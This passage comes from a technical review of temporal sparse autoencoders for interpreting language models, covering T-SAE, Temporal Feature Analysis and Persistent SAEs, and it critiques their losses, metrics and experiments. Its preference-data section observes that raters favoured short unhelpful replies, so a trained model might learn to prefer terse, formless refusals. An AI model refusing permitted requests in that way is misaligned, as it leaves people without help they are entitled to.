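The same thing happens with individual latents. Suppose that the high-level group has a biology latent with value 1 in the biology text, a law latent with value 1 in the judgment, and a third latent with value $c$ at every token of both. Adjacent codes within a text then match for any $c$, but codes from different texts have a similarity of $c^2/(1+c^2)$. The loss rises from 0.627 at $c = 0$ to 0.948 at $c = 1$ and 1.289 at $c = 3$, and approaches 1.386 as $c$ grows and the constant latent dominates the codes. A squared-distance penalty between adjacent codes would be zero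 in every case.

### What follows from the missing temperature

Contrastive methods usually divide each similarity by a small number, the temperature, before taking the exponential. Bhalla and colleagues' printed formula has no temperature. This matters more for SAE codes than for most networks because the entries of a code are never negative, so the cosine similarities lie between 0 and 1 and each exponential lies between 1 and 2.72.

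With a temperature of 0.1, the loss in the two-pair example would fall from 0.880 to 0.012, and training would barely change the codes further. Without a temperature, the loss can't get near zero. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, a code that matches its predecessor perfectly and shares nothing with the other 999 still gives the correct match a probability of only $e/(e+999)$, or 0.27 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a constant code. The loss is 13.82 for constant codes and 11.82 for these perfectly matched ones, and the gap is less than 2 for any batch size. Training therefore keeps pulling adjacent codes towards exact agreement, even when they are already easy to tell from the rest.

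The negatives also carry nearly equal weight, since no exponential can be more than 2.72 times another. A low temperature would concentrate the pressure on the unrelated codes that look most similar. For a large batch, when most similarities are small, the printed loss is close to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} \approx 2\log N - \frac{2}{N}\sum_i s_{ii} + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij},$$

which says to raise the average similarity within pairs and lower the average similarity across the batch. In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues propose a linear loss of this kind as future work, because it might suit the geometry of SAE codes better and train faster. If their training followed the printed formula, the switch should change little.

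In this form, the loss penalises an active latent in proportion to how many other pairs in the batch share it. A latent for legal text adds little to the loss because few pairs come from legal texts. A latent for English text would be active in most of the Pile, the training collection, so it would be almost a constant for this loss. The negatives thus discourage some of the longest-lasting features a model could have. They also treat two pairs from different biology texts as unrelated, which favours codes that identify the passage over codes that identify its subject.

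The loss as printed also sums the reconstruction errors over the batch but averages the contrastive term, so the temporal part would matter less as the batch grew. These calculations all follow the formula in the paper, and a temperature or a different normalisation in the released code would change them.

### Reconstruction and descriptions

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and BatchTopK at $k = 20$. The baselines were a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE of the same size and sparsity. The Matryoshka SAE is the more informative comparison because it had the same 20/80 split and, as described, lacks only the T-SAE's contrastive term. Loading the previous token's activation alongside each token's doubles the memory needed for a given batch size.

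| Model | SAE | FVE | Share of latents that ever fire | Autointerp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | T-SAE | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | T-SAE | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The contrastive term lowers FVE by at most 0.01. The autointerp scores, with Llama-3.3-70B writing and judging the descriptions, are the same on Gemma and slightly lower on Pythia, where the spread across latents (about 0.16) is several times the gap. The temporal loss therefore did little damage on either measure, but neither takes token order into account, so they can't detect a benefit from it.

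Bhalla and colleagues also measured absorption, which is what happened when the "Lily" latent took over from the general latent for female words and names. The average absorption fraction was 0.24 for the T-SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, both with a standard deviation of 0.16. According to the paper's text, the T-SAE has fewer split features, but its table lists more, 2.19 per concept against 1.96 for the Matryoshka SAE. Given the spread, the two SAEs are probably about equal.

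### Smoothness

To test whether the high-level latents change less from token to token, Bhalla and colleagues take each latent that fires at least once in a sequence and find its largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to how much the activation itself changed:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_t \frac{|f_{t,i} - f_{t-1,i}|}{\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|_2},$$

where $n$ is the number of such latents. They then average $\Delta$ over sequences. A lower score means a smoother latent. On Gemma the high-level group scored 0.10 in the T-SAE and 0.15 in the Matryoshka SAE, and on Pythia it scored 0.09 and 0.12.

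The formula keeps only the largest jump, so it measures persistence less well than its name suggests. If the language model's activation changes by the same amount at every step, a latent with the values 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 over six tokens gets the same score as one with the values 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, although the first stays on for four tokens and the second turns on and off. The score also depends on the size of a latent's values, so a group of weakly active latents would look smooth.

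Three other measures in the appendix are sensitive to flicker. The Fourier measure compares the fast and slow components of a latent's values along the sequence. The wavelet measure makes a similar comparison by repeatedly averaging neighbouring tokens and tracking the differences this removes. The third compares the latent's variance with the variance of its moving average over eight tokens. Lower values mean smoother latents in all four rows, and the values for the largest jump match those for Gemma.

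| Measure | T-SAE, all | T-SAE, high-level | T-SAE, low-level | Matryoshka, all | Matryoshka, high-level | Matryoshka, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest jump | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Fourier | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Wavelet | 8.33 | 3.85 | 13.96 | 8.09 | 7.94 | 9.17 |
| Moving average | 5.42 | 3.17 | 8.21 | 5.59 | 5.87 | 4.99 |

The T-SAE's high-level group varies about half as fast as the Matryoshka SAE's on the wavelet and moving-average measures, which is better evidence for persistence than the largest jump. The two groups barely differ on the Fourier measure. Across whole dictionaries, the T-SAE and the Matryoshka SAE are nearly equal on everything except the largest jump. The contrastive loss therefore seems to have moved slow latents into one group and fast latents into the other without making the dictionary as a whole much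 smoother. That is useful for finding slow latents, but it's a weaker result than learning more of them. Run lengths, which Cagnetta and Acevedo measured for ordinary SAEs, would show persistence more directly, but Bhalla and colleagues do not report any.

### Probes for topic, source and part of speech

The main evidence that slow latents carry meaning comes from probes. Bhalla and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering dozens of school and professional subjects, and encoded the last 20 tokens of each. They gave every token three labels: the exam's subject, such as European history or professional medicine, for semantics; the question it came from, for context; and its part of speech, assigned by an automatic tagger, for syntax. Sparse probes predicted each label from the 1, 5, 10 or 20 latents whose average values differed most between examples with and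 without that label. Dense probes used the whole code.

On Gemma, T-SAE codes gave clearly higher accuracy than both baselines on subject and source question, with little or no loss on part of speech. Bhalla and colleagues report the same trends on Pythia, and on Wikipedia articles and a web corpus sorted by domain. In the Pythia ablations below, replacing the contrastive loss lowers accuracy by 0.07 on subject and 0.10 on source question.

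The training loss rewards codes that identify tokens from the same passage, and the context probe tests for much the same thing, so its value as independent evidence is doubtful. The subject probe is a better test because training used no subject labels. However, the paper doesn't describe how each question's tokens were split between the probe's training and test sets. If some were in both sets, the probe could predict the subject from a code that only identified the question.

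Probing the two groups of latents separately showed that the T-SAE only partly separates meaning from grammar. The low-level group is mostly syntactic, but the high-level group contains both kinds of information. The high-level group holds more information about subject and source than the low-level group, and part of speech can be recovered from the low-level group alone. In the Matryoshka SAE, by contrast, almost all the information of every kind is in the high-level group. But the T-SAE's part-of-speech information is spread equally over both groups. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this in the appendix and attribute it to the nested loss, which rewards any latent that helps the high-level group reconstruct the activation. Word class accounts for a large part of the activation, so the high-level group learns to represent it too.

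Bhalla and colleagues also plot the codes with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional data onto a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. The high-level T-SAE codes cluster by subject and by question, while the Matryoshka codes cluster by part of speech. The main figure compares only the T-SAE's high-level latents with the entire Matryoshka code, so some of the contrast comes from leaving out the T-SAE's low-level latents. The only result on a larger model is also a t-SNE plot. Bhalla and colleagues trained a T-SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a fifth of the usual number of steps and found similar clusters, but they report no probe scores for it.

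### Changing the design

The ablations use Pythia-160M and the MMLU probes with five latents. Each entry is the change from the standard T-SAE.

| Change | FVE | Smoothness of high-level group (+ is rougher) | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| 50/50 split | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
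| 10/90 split | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Squared distance instead of the contrastive loss | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

In the first row, the second token of each pair came from up to about 25 positions back instead of the position just before. This change rewards features that last longer. The probes became much better at identifying the source question and correspondingly worse at identifying part of speech, while accuracy on the subject hardly changed. A larger high-level group had almost the same effect. If longer-range agreement taught the T-SAE more about what a text means, the subject probe should have improved too. The pattern fits a loss whose negatives push the T-SAE to distinguish one passage from another, whatever the passages are about.

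The squared-distance penalty did worse on subject and source question, consistent with the argument about collapse, while reconstruction improved slightly and more latents stayed in use. The smoothness score of the high-level group rose by 0.07, from 0.09 to 0.16. That is higher (rougher) than the 0.12 of the Matryoshka SAE, which had no temporal loss, and it is strange because a penalty on change should not make latents change more. Bhalla and colleagues don't discuss this, but the score's reliance on the single largest jump may explain it. The table has no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in any column could be noise.

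### Spliced texts

Bhalla and colleagues plot the eight most active latents of the Gemma T-SAE at every token in one sequence that joins a biology question about herbicide, an 1832 letter by Charles Darwin, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm*, and an algebra question. The active latents change near the joins and are fairly steady within each text. The *Animal Farm* article activates a latent described as "Historical literature and academic writing", and the biology question produces a repeating pattern, with one cycle for each answer option.

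A second spliced text joins Newton's *Principia* in Latin, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita. The T-SAE's top latents include "Non-english text" and "Worship and spiritual practices". The Matryoshka SAE's top latents include ones for the word "the" and for sentence endings, and they fire across all three texts.

Some T-SAE latents keep firing after the text they describe has ended. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model retains earlier context and that the T-SAE reveals it. The encoder reads only the current activation, so the T-SAE itself can't carry the signal over from earlier tokens. Either the activation still contains traces of the earlier text, or the latent responds to something broader than its label. Removing the earlier passage and checking whether the latent still fires would distinguish these two explanations.

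The displays are hand-picked examples with joins that are about as abrupt as possible, whereas ordinary documents move between subjects gradually. Several of the eight latents also have labels that describe the form of the text more than its content, such as "Numbers and years" and "Quoted speech and text within quotations".

### Preference data

Bhalla and colleagues also applied a T-SAE to HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which human raters chose the better of two replies. Developers use such data to train models to be harmless. They ran the T-SAE over the first 1,000 examples, averaged each latent over each reply, and ranked latents by how much higher the average was in rejected replies than in chosen ones. The top 15 included latents for crime and malicious activities, violent or aggressive behaviour, and social issues and controversy, as one would hope. Others, such as transition words,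 legal and formal language, and quotes and speech, had no obvious connection with harm.

Reading the examples suggested an explanation. Raters often had to choose between a harmful reply and an unhelpful one, and they preferred the unhelpful one, which might be a single irrelevant sentence. The harmful reply was longer and included quotations and references. Rejected replies averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8 (p = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰). The latents that looked unrelated to harm also correlated more strongly with this length difference than the latents for crime or violence did. A model trained on these ratings might therefore learn to prefer short, formless refusals.

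Counting tokens is enough to find the length gap, but the T-SAE's odd latents prompted that check, so nobody had to think of length beforehand. That is a fair use of an unsupervised method, though not all of the ranking was so useful. The top latent, with a difference of 0.17 against 0.10 for the next, is labelled "varied text concepts", and the eleventh is labelled "the word the".

For comparison, the top latents of a Matryoshka SAE included "specific bicycle components" and "references to ecosystem dynamics and environmental conditions". According to the figure in Bhalla and colleagues, this was the public SAE on Neuronpedia, not the one they had trained to match the T-SAE. It has about twice as many latents, and their descriptions are narrower. Averaging over a whole reply also favours latents that stay active for most of it. The two dictionaries differ in several ways, so the comparison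 doesn't isolate the effect of the temporal loss.

### Steering

Steering a model with an SAE means raising the value of a latent while the model is writing and checking whether the text shifts towards the latent's concept. Bhalla and colleagues encoded Gemma-2-2B's activation, increased one latent, decoded the result, and added back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen latent changed. They tried nine strengths from 10 to 15,000. Llama-3.3-70B gave each output two scores from 0 to 3, one for the presence of the concept and one for coherence, and the researchers checked the grading by hand.

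When used for steering, the T-SAE gave more coherent text for the same degree of success, averaged over 30 features, than either Bhalla and colleagues' own Matryoshka SAE or the public one from Neuronpedia. It also worked over a wider range of steering strengths. The Matryoshka SAEs had little effect at low strengths and made the model repeat the same tokens at high ones. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this happens because steering holds a latent at a high value throughout a text, which is normal for a latent that usually stays active across many tokens but unnatural for one that usually fires on a single word.

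The list of features doesn't quite fit that explanation. Seven of its 29 entries have index numbers beyond the first 20 percent of the dictionary, so they belong to the low-level group, to which the contrastive loss was not applied. They include vaccines, psychological concepts, metastasis, and smells and scents. Bhalla and colleagues report only averages over all the features. Separate results for the two groups would show whether training for consistency is what helps. Vaccines and metastasis are plainly matters of content, so finding them in the low-level group also raises a question about the original split between slow meaning and fast grammar.

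The comparison between SAEs is also approximate. The researchers looked for a similar latent in each dictionary, but the grader judged each output against that SAE's own description. For example, the T-SAE's latent was described as "words related to Colorado or colon", while the Neuronpedia SAE was steered towards references to the state of Ohio. Bhalla and colleagues note that the Neuronpedia descriptions are more specific, so that SAE's outputs may have come close to the concept without matching the wording. Every SAE's average score for the presence of the concept was below 2, the grade for text "mostly related" to it. All the competitors were SAEs, so the experiment does not show whether the T-SAE steers better than the simple baselines that beat SAEs in earlier studies.

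### Use as a measuring instrument

In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), other researchers used the T-SAE to study how problem difficulty affects reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, in which a model attempts a problem several times and an automatic checker rewards correct final answers. They sorted mathematics problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts before training, with "hard" meaning never, and trained a separate copy on each of the easy, medium and hard sets. Medium problems helped most. Hard ones gave unstable results, partly because the checker rewarded lucky answers with no reasoning behind them.

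To see what had changed inside the models, they trained a T-SAE on layer 16 of a model trained on all the problems, froze it, and applied it to the other models at successive training steps. They scored each latent by how much more it fired on a list of words typical of reasoning than on other words. A latent counted as newly emerging for one difficulty level if its score rose steadily during training on that level and stayed flat or rose much less for the other two. They found 5 such latents for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard. Hard problems therefore changed more latents, but the changes were not improvements. At the level of single tokens, training on hard problems often weakened latents for drawing conclusions and strengthened latents for letters that name points in geometry or subscripts in formulas.

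The study then used the latents in training. Its method gives more weight to the parts of an answer that precede large changes in the reasoning latents, and uses the latents to rank attempts when the checker gives all of them the same reward. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 38.4 percent, against 36.7 for ordinary training on all the problems and 30.9 for training on hard problems alone. All of the gain over ordinary training came from two small tests, and accuracy on the other three was slightly lower. On the 2024 AIME, a contest with 30 problems, accuracy was 16.7 percent against 10, or five correct answers instead of three.

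The study uses a T-SAE because reasoning extends over many tokens, and an appendix compares it with an ordinary SAE as a probe. But the list of reasoning words favors latents that fire on particular tokens, which a per-token SAE is good at finding. The main results don't include a version of the training method with an ordinary SAE, so the modest gain can't be credited to the temporal loss. The T-SAE was also trained on one model, then frozen and used to measure others. A latent may therefore appear to weaken because the measured model's activations have drifted from those the T-SAE was trained on.

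## What the predictable component contained: stories, ambiguous sentences, in-context graphs and dialogue

The T-SAE changes only the training loss. Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), the design of Lubana and colleagues, changes the architecture and rebuilds each activation as the sum of two components. An attention layer combines encodings of earlier tokens into a dense predictable code, which gives the predictable component. A sparse novel code gives the novel component, which covers what the earlier tokens leave unexplained. The training loss measures the error of the sum.

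Lubana and colleagues examined the two codes on four kinds of text whose structure unfolds over many tokens: short stories, misleading sentences, random walks on a graph of words, and chat transcripts. In all four, the predictable code matched the structure better than the codes of per-token SAEs did. It is less clear whether this match reflects structure in the language model or would appear with any average over recent tokens.

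Lubana and colleagues compared the TFA with ReLU SAEs (the early design with an L1 penalty), TopK SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs. They trained all of them on the same billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They had first tried public SAEs, but the results varied greatly with the source, which suggests that the per-token results below depend on training details. They repeated some experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and saw similar patterns, but the SAEs for that model had not finished training, so that comparison is only a rough check.

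### What averaging does by itself

Averaging activations over recent tokens can make nearby tokens look alike even in a passage with no structure. If the activations were pure noise, with unrelated vectors of equal length, and each were replaced with the average of the last 20, neighbouring averages would share 19 of their 20 vectors and have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The similarity would fall by 0.05 for each further token of distance and reach zero at 20 tokens, so the averages would trace a smooth path.

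Attention in a TFA does something similar with learned weights, so the natural baseline is a plain moving average of the raw activations. Lubana and colleagues don't report this baseline for any of the four experiments, though they plot raw activations beside the codes for stories, dialogue and graphs, and they trained a version of TFA with only the predictable component. The baseline is practical to run, since *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of video models, uses temporal smoothing applied after training as a control.

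TFA's weights depend on the current token, and its attention maps show blocks that seem to match parts of a text. TFA could therefore stop drawing on an event as soon as it ends, whereas a plain 20-token average would keep mixing it in for another 20 tokens. Sharp changes in the predictable component where events end would be good evidence for TFA.

### Stories: smooth paths

The first stories come from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and have up to 100 tokens. Lubana and colleagues mapped the code at each token to a point in three dimensions with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, and joined the points in reading order. They measured how much the path winds by its tortuosity, which is lower for straighter paths. The simplest version of this measure is the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. The table gives the values from the conference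 version for one story, in which a baby picks out a case of jewels to show his parents, and for one conversation from the dialogue experiment.

| | Raw activations | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | TFA novel | TFA predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 76.9 | 108.6 | 86.9 | 1069 | 98.2 | 2.8 |
| Conversation | 24.8 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 26.5 | 30.0 | 2.0 |

(The 1069 may be a misprint for 106.9.)

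The predictable code follows a far straighter path than anything else in the table. Lubana and colleagues connect this to temporal straightening, an effect neuroscientists have observed in brain recordings of people following stories, and suggest that the language model straightens its activations too. But the raw activations wind almost as much as the TopK codes, so the SAEs didn't destroy a plainly visible smooth path. The straightness appears only after TFA has averaged. One could test the role of averaging by running the trained TFA on the same activations in shuffled order. If the path remained nearly as straight, averaging would be the explanation.

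The version with only the predictable component gives some evidence against that explanation. It is also an attention layer that averages earlier tokens, but its paths wind much more and its groups of tokens are less distinct. The straighter paths and clearer groups therefore depend on training the two components together. This doesn't show that they are more accurate, because the ablated version also reconstructs activations badly, with an FVE of 0.29 on stories against 0.73 for the full TFA.

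Lubana and colleagues also grouped the tokens of each story by the similarity of their codes. The SAE codes tended to group tokens by word, putting the seven uses of "and" in the jewel story together. The predictable code grouped neighbouring tokens into stretches that look like events, which a reader of per-token codes would miss. But a moving average would also group neighbours, and the match with events here is a judgement by eye.

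### Slow and fast parts of the signal

To measure the difference, Lubana and colleagues split each story's activations into slow and fast parts with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of cycles of different speeds. According to their appendix, the slow part contained the cycles at least 20 tokens long (those below a tenth of the highest possible frequency) and held about half of the signal.

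They then compared each code with each part using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA computes the similarity between every pair of tokens, once in the code and once in the part, and measures how well the two sets of similarities agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (a perfect match).

| | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | TFA novel | TFA predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow part | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
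| Fast part | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

TFA separates the slow and fast parts much more cleanly than the SAEs do, and the scores for its two codes are nearly the reverse of each other. The training loss has no frequency term, so this supports the claim that the design sorts information by how quickly it changes. The SAE codes resemble the fast part more, but their score of 0.35 on the slow part is well above zero. They mix the two kinds of information, as expected from the persistent latents that Cagnetta and Acevedo found in ordinary SAEs.

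But the slow part is a smoothed copy of the raw activations, so applying the same filter to the activations would score 1 on this test by definition. The filter also uses later tokens, which TFA doesn't have access to, so a fair baseline would average only earlier tokens. That baseline might score higher or lower than 0.75. Without that score, the result shows that the predictable code behaves like a smoothed signal but not that it improves on one.

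### Stories with marked events

To test on text with known event boundaries, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories, most under 150 tokens, with sudden changes of event. GPT-5 also labelled the events, and the researchers checked that the labels looked reasonable. In the paper's example, two girls admire the night sky, and then one opens her laptop and types a Python program to average the number of stars. A switch from prose to code is easier to detect than most changes of event because the vocabulary changes too.

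Lubana and colleagues subtracted the average code to remove what all tokens share, then compared the average cosine similarity of tokens in the same event with that of tokens in different events. They report that the predictable code had much higher similarity within events than across them, while the other codes were generally low on both. In the conference version, similarity within events is 0.13 for TopK and 0.12 for BatchTopK, and similarity across events is 0.02 and 0.01. One of the two TFA codes has 0.56 within events and −0.04 across them. Its column is labeled as the novel code, which contradicts the text. The label is probably a mistake, because the appendix describes the novel code as showing only minimal local similarity.

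Even with the labels settled, the distance between tokens confounds the test. In a story of 120 tokens with four events of 30 tokens each, two tokens in the same event are on average about 10 tokens apart, while two in different events are on average 50 apart. Any code that changes gradually will therefore be more similar within events than between them, wherever the boundaries are.

In the noise example, 20-token averages of unrelated vectors in such a story have an average similarity of 0.50 within events and 0.04 across them. Subtracting the mean over the story changes these to about 0.4 and −0.1. Averaging noise therefore produces a gap of about 0.5, which is most of the 0.60 reported for TFA.

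A fair test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within one event and some on either side of a boundary. A moving average of noise would show no difference between the two kinds of pair. TFA might well show one, since its similarity maps appear to have square blocks, where a moving average of noise would give a band of constant width. But Lubana and colleagues don't report similarity at matched distances.

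They also added random noise to the activations before encoding them. As the noise grew, the similarity map of the predictable code merged into fewer and larger blocks. They interpret this as a sign that the code represents events at several scales. The full TFA's FVE also fell more slowly than the SAEs' FVE, which dropped to about zero at some noise level.

The activations had an average length of 1, and the noise scale went up to 0.04. If that scale applies to each of the 2,304 entries, the noise vector at the top setting has a length of 1.92, nearly twice that of the signal. Averaging over 20 tokens shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 4.5, so a method that averages should be less affected. That makes TFA more robust in practice, but the robustness is little evidence that its code represents events.

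### Sentences that mislead

A garden-path sentence leads readers to a wrong analysis that a later word overturns. In "The old man the boat", most readers take "the old man" as a phrase and have to start over when they reach "the boat", because "man" is the verb and "the old" is its subject. Earlier research found that language models can often analyse such sentences correctly. Lubana and colleagues asked which codes reflect the correct analysis.

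They began with similarity maps and clusters for individual sentences. The predictable code linked "man" with the words it belongs with in the correct parse, while they describe the SAE codes as following the misleading cue. For a larger test, GPT-5 wrote 50 garden-path sentences and 50 controls, which removed the ambiguity by changing a word, as in "The sailors man the boat", or by adding a comma. They divided each sentence into subject phrase, verb and object phrase, averaged the codes in each phrase, and computed the cosine similarities.

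They reasoned that a model can't settle the analysis until it reaches the object, so it must keep all the possible analyses in the same representation until then. They therefore expected the verb to be about as similar to the subject in garden-path sentences as in controls, and much more similar to the object than to the subject. The values below come from the conference version by Lubana and colleagues. Set A appears to be the garden-path sentences and set B the controls, but the argument below holds either way.

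| | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | TFA novel | TFA predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, verb and subject | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| Set A, verb and object | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Set B, verb and subject | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Set B, verb and object | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Every code in both sets puts the verb closer to the object than to the subject, as expected. The SAEs do this as well as TFA does, and BatchTopK has a larger gap than TFA in set A. If set A contains the garden-path sentences, the table doesn't fit the description of SAEs as following the misleading cue, because a code that treated "the old man" as one phrase should put "man" close to "the old".

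The predictable code stands out because its values barely change between the ambiguous sentences and the unambiguous controls. Lubana and colleagues take this as evidence that the code reflects the ambiguity, but the reasoning is hard to follow, because a code that ignored the ambiguity would give the same values for both sets, and one would expect a code that registered it to give different values.

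A running average of unrelated vectors also meets both expectations. If each of the five words in "The old man the boat" has an unrelated vector of the same length, and the code at each word is the average of all the vectors so far, the code for "man" has a similarity of 0.73 to the subject phrase and 0.85 to the object phrase. The object scores higher because the averages at its words include the vectors for "The", "old" and "man". The values are the same for "The sailors man the boat", or for any other five words. The actual test sentences had 20 to 40 tokens, so this calculation doesn't predict their values, but it shows that neither expected pattern requires any knowledge of grammar. The table has no column for raw activations or their averages.

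A language model reads from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't depend on "the boat". Evidence that the model has found the correct analysis must come from activations at "the boat" or later. A stronger experiment would give the ambiguous opening two continuations, one that confirms the first analysis and one that overturns it, and check whether the code changes at the deciding word.

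### A graph learned from the prompt

The third experiment uses a structure that the model can't have learned in training. Lubana and colleagues followed a task by Park and colleagues, in which nine common words, such as "apple" and "car", occupy random places on a 3×3 grid. A random walk moves from a word to one of its neighbours, and the prompt is the list of words visited, 500 tokens long. After enough of the walk, the language model begins to predict neighbours of the current word. The activations also come to reflect the grid. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, and the raw activations already form the grid when plotted along two of these directions.

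Lubana and colleagues made the same plot for each code. They computed three principal components and plotted whichever consecutive pair showed the graph best. The predictable code showed the grid clearly, while the SAE codes and the novel code showed it only in part. Since the raw activations show the grid without any dictionary, this result is better evidence that SAEs blur structure than that TFA discovers it. It is still a fair criticism of SAEs, because someone who looked only at their codes would see less of the structure than someone who looked at the activations.

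Here too, averaging would probably be enough. Words visited recently on a random walk are close together on the grid, so a list of recent words is already a rough indication of position. Let $P$ be the 9×9 matrix whose row $i$ gives the probabilities of moving from word $i$ to each of the others. Represent each word by a one-hot vector and, at each visit to word $i$, average the vectors of the previous 20 words. Over many visits, the mean of these averages is row $i$ of

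$$A = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} P^k,$$

because a random walk of this kind looks the same run backwards. Apart from the constant direction, the eigenvalues of $P$ on this grid are 0.577 (twice), −0.577 (twice), −1 and 0 (three times). The two eigenvectors for 0.577 are the left–right and up–down positions on the grid. The averaging leaves these with a weight of 0.068, against 0.018 in size for the pair at −0.577 and nothing for the rest. PCA on the nine rows of $A$ therefore recovers the 3×3 grid from nothing more than which words came recently. For single tokens the picture would be noisier.

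The intervention is better evidence because it tests whether the model uses the information. Lubana and colleagues took walks of different lengths and replaced the last token's position in the two-dimensional PCA plane with that of a target word. They then checked whether the model predicted neighbours of the target as the next word, as it should if it uses the code. With the predictable code, this worked for 4 of the 9 words. They write in the main text that no other code allowed such edits, but report in the appendix that 2 of those 4 words also responded to an edit of the novel code.

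The edit worked for 4 of 9 words, which is encouraging for a structure the model had only just inferred, though it failed for the other five. Lubana and colleagues don't report the same edit on the raw activations, whose PCA plane also shows the grid, so we can't tell whether TFA makes the edit possible or only preserves what was already there.

The comparison with SAEs may also favour the predictable code because that code varies along relatively few directions. According to the appendix, predictable codes have about 20 to 30 effective directions, and novel codes about 400. Two principal components can therefore hold a much larger share of a predictable code, and replacing them changes the activation more. An SAE could represent the word's position and still fail this test if the information lay outside the two dimensions that the researchers edited.

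### Dialogue

In the last of the four tests, Lubana and colleagues used the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection of chats between users and an assistant. The activations came from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, but the TFA and the SAEs had been trained only on the base version, so the test also shows how well each method transfers to a related model.

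UMAP projected the raw activations and each code to two dimensions. In the map of the predictable code, user tokens and assistant tokens formed separate regions that joined smoothly, and tokens within each region ran in order from early to late. The other codes gave diffuse clouds with weaker separation between speakers. A single conversation followed a smooth curve on the predictable code's map. Its tortuosity was 2.0, as shown in the table for stories, compared with 24.8 for the raw activations and 26.5 to 32.2 for the SAEs and the novel code.

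The separation between speakers persisted when the model changed, which is a good sign for the method. But speaker and position are closely linked in this sample because most of the conversations contain only one turn within the first 350 tokens, with the user's message followed by the assistant's reply. A code that recorded only position would partly separate the speakers, as would one that slowly drifted from the style of the question to the style of the answer. Conversations with several turns would be more informative, because the path of a code that represents the speaker should return to the user's region when the user speaks again. The sample includes conversations of up to four turns, but Lubana and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

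The plots also don't show that other codes lack information about the speaker. UMAP shows the strongest patterns in the data, so a per-token code can encode the speaker's identity in one latent even when its map mostly reflects the words. Training a probe to identify the speaker from each code, and from raw activations, would test this directly. As in the stories, a moving average of raw activations would almost certainly also follow a straighter path than the activations themselves, so the low tortuosity adds little evidence on its own.

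### The novel component

The predictable code is dense because TFA doesn't limit how many of its latents are active. Lubana and colleagues describe this code through maps, clusters and similarities rather than describing individual latents. Their experiments suggest that it organises a story by event, but a reader can't look up a latent and learn which event it stands for. Readers who want to browse latents with short descriptions, as they would with a familiar SAE, have to use the novel code.

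To show that this still works, they ran a standard procedure on the novel latents. For each one, the procedure collects the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, computes which next words its direction makes more or less likely, and puts both on a card like those on Neuronpedia. They print example cards for four categories (optimism, manipulation, university and slang) beside cards for Gemma Scope latents, and the two sets look equally readable. The full list is on Neuronpedia.

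Four hand-picked categories show that readable novel latents exist, but not how common they are, since Lubana and colleagues report no autointerp score. Luo and colleagues scored TFA's novel code and their own Persistent SAE with the same protocol, and the novel code scored lower on both models they tested. They have an interest in the result because they designed the competing method, but theirs is the only quantitative comparison of the two designs so far. A lower score would not be surprising if the predictable component captures some of what a readable latent would otherwise represent. The CKA scores are consistent with this, since the novel code resembles the slow part of the signal less than any of the SAE codes do (0.19 against at least 0.35).

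Lubana and colleagues also did not systematically change novel latents during generation to see whether the text changed accordingly, and they leave that causal test to future work. Apart from the edits on the word grid, the evidence for both components comes from observing their codes, not from changing them and measuring the effect on the model.

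## Persistent SAEs: learning how long each feature lasts

A T-SAE fixes in advance which fifth of its latents should be slow, and TFA puts slow and fast information into separate components. Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE instead gives each latent a running state that fades from token to token, and learns a separate fading rate for each latent from the reconstruction loss. The learned rates varied widely, but most were very fast.

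### Persistence in ordinary latents

The design is based on measurements of SAEs with no temporal prior. Cagnetta and Acevedo had measured how long a latent stays on. Luo and colleagues looked at the activation itself, because a language model may keep representing a feature after the latent drops below its threshold. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 20$.

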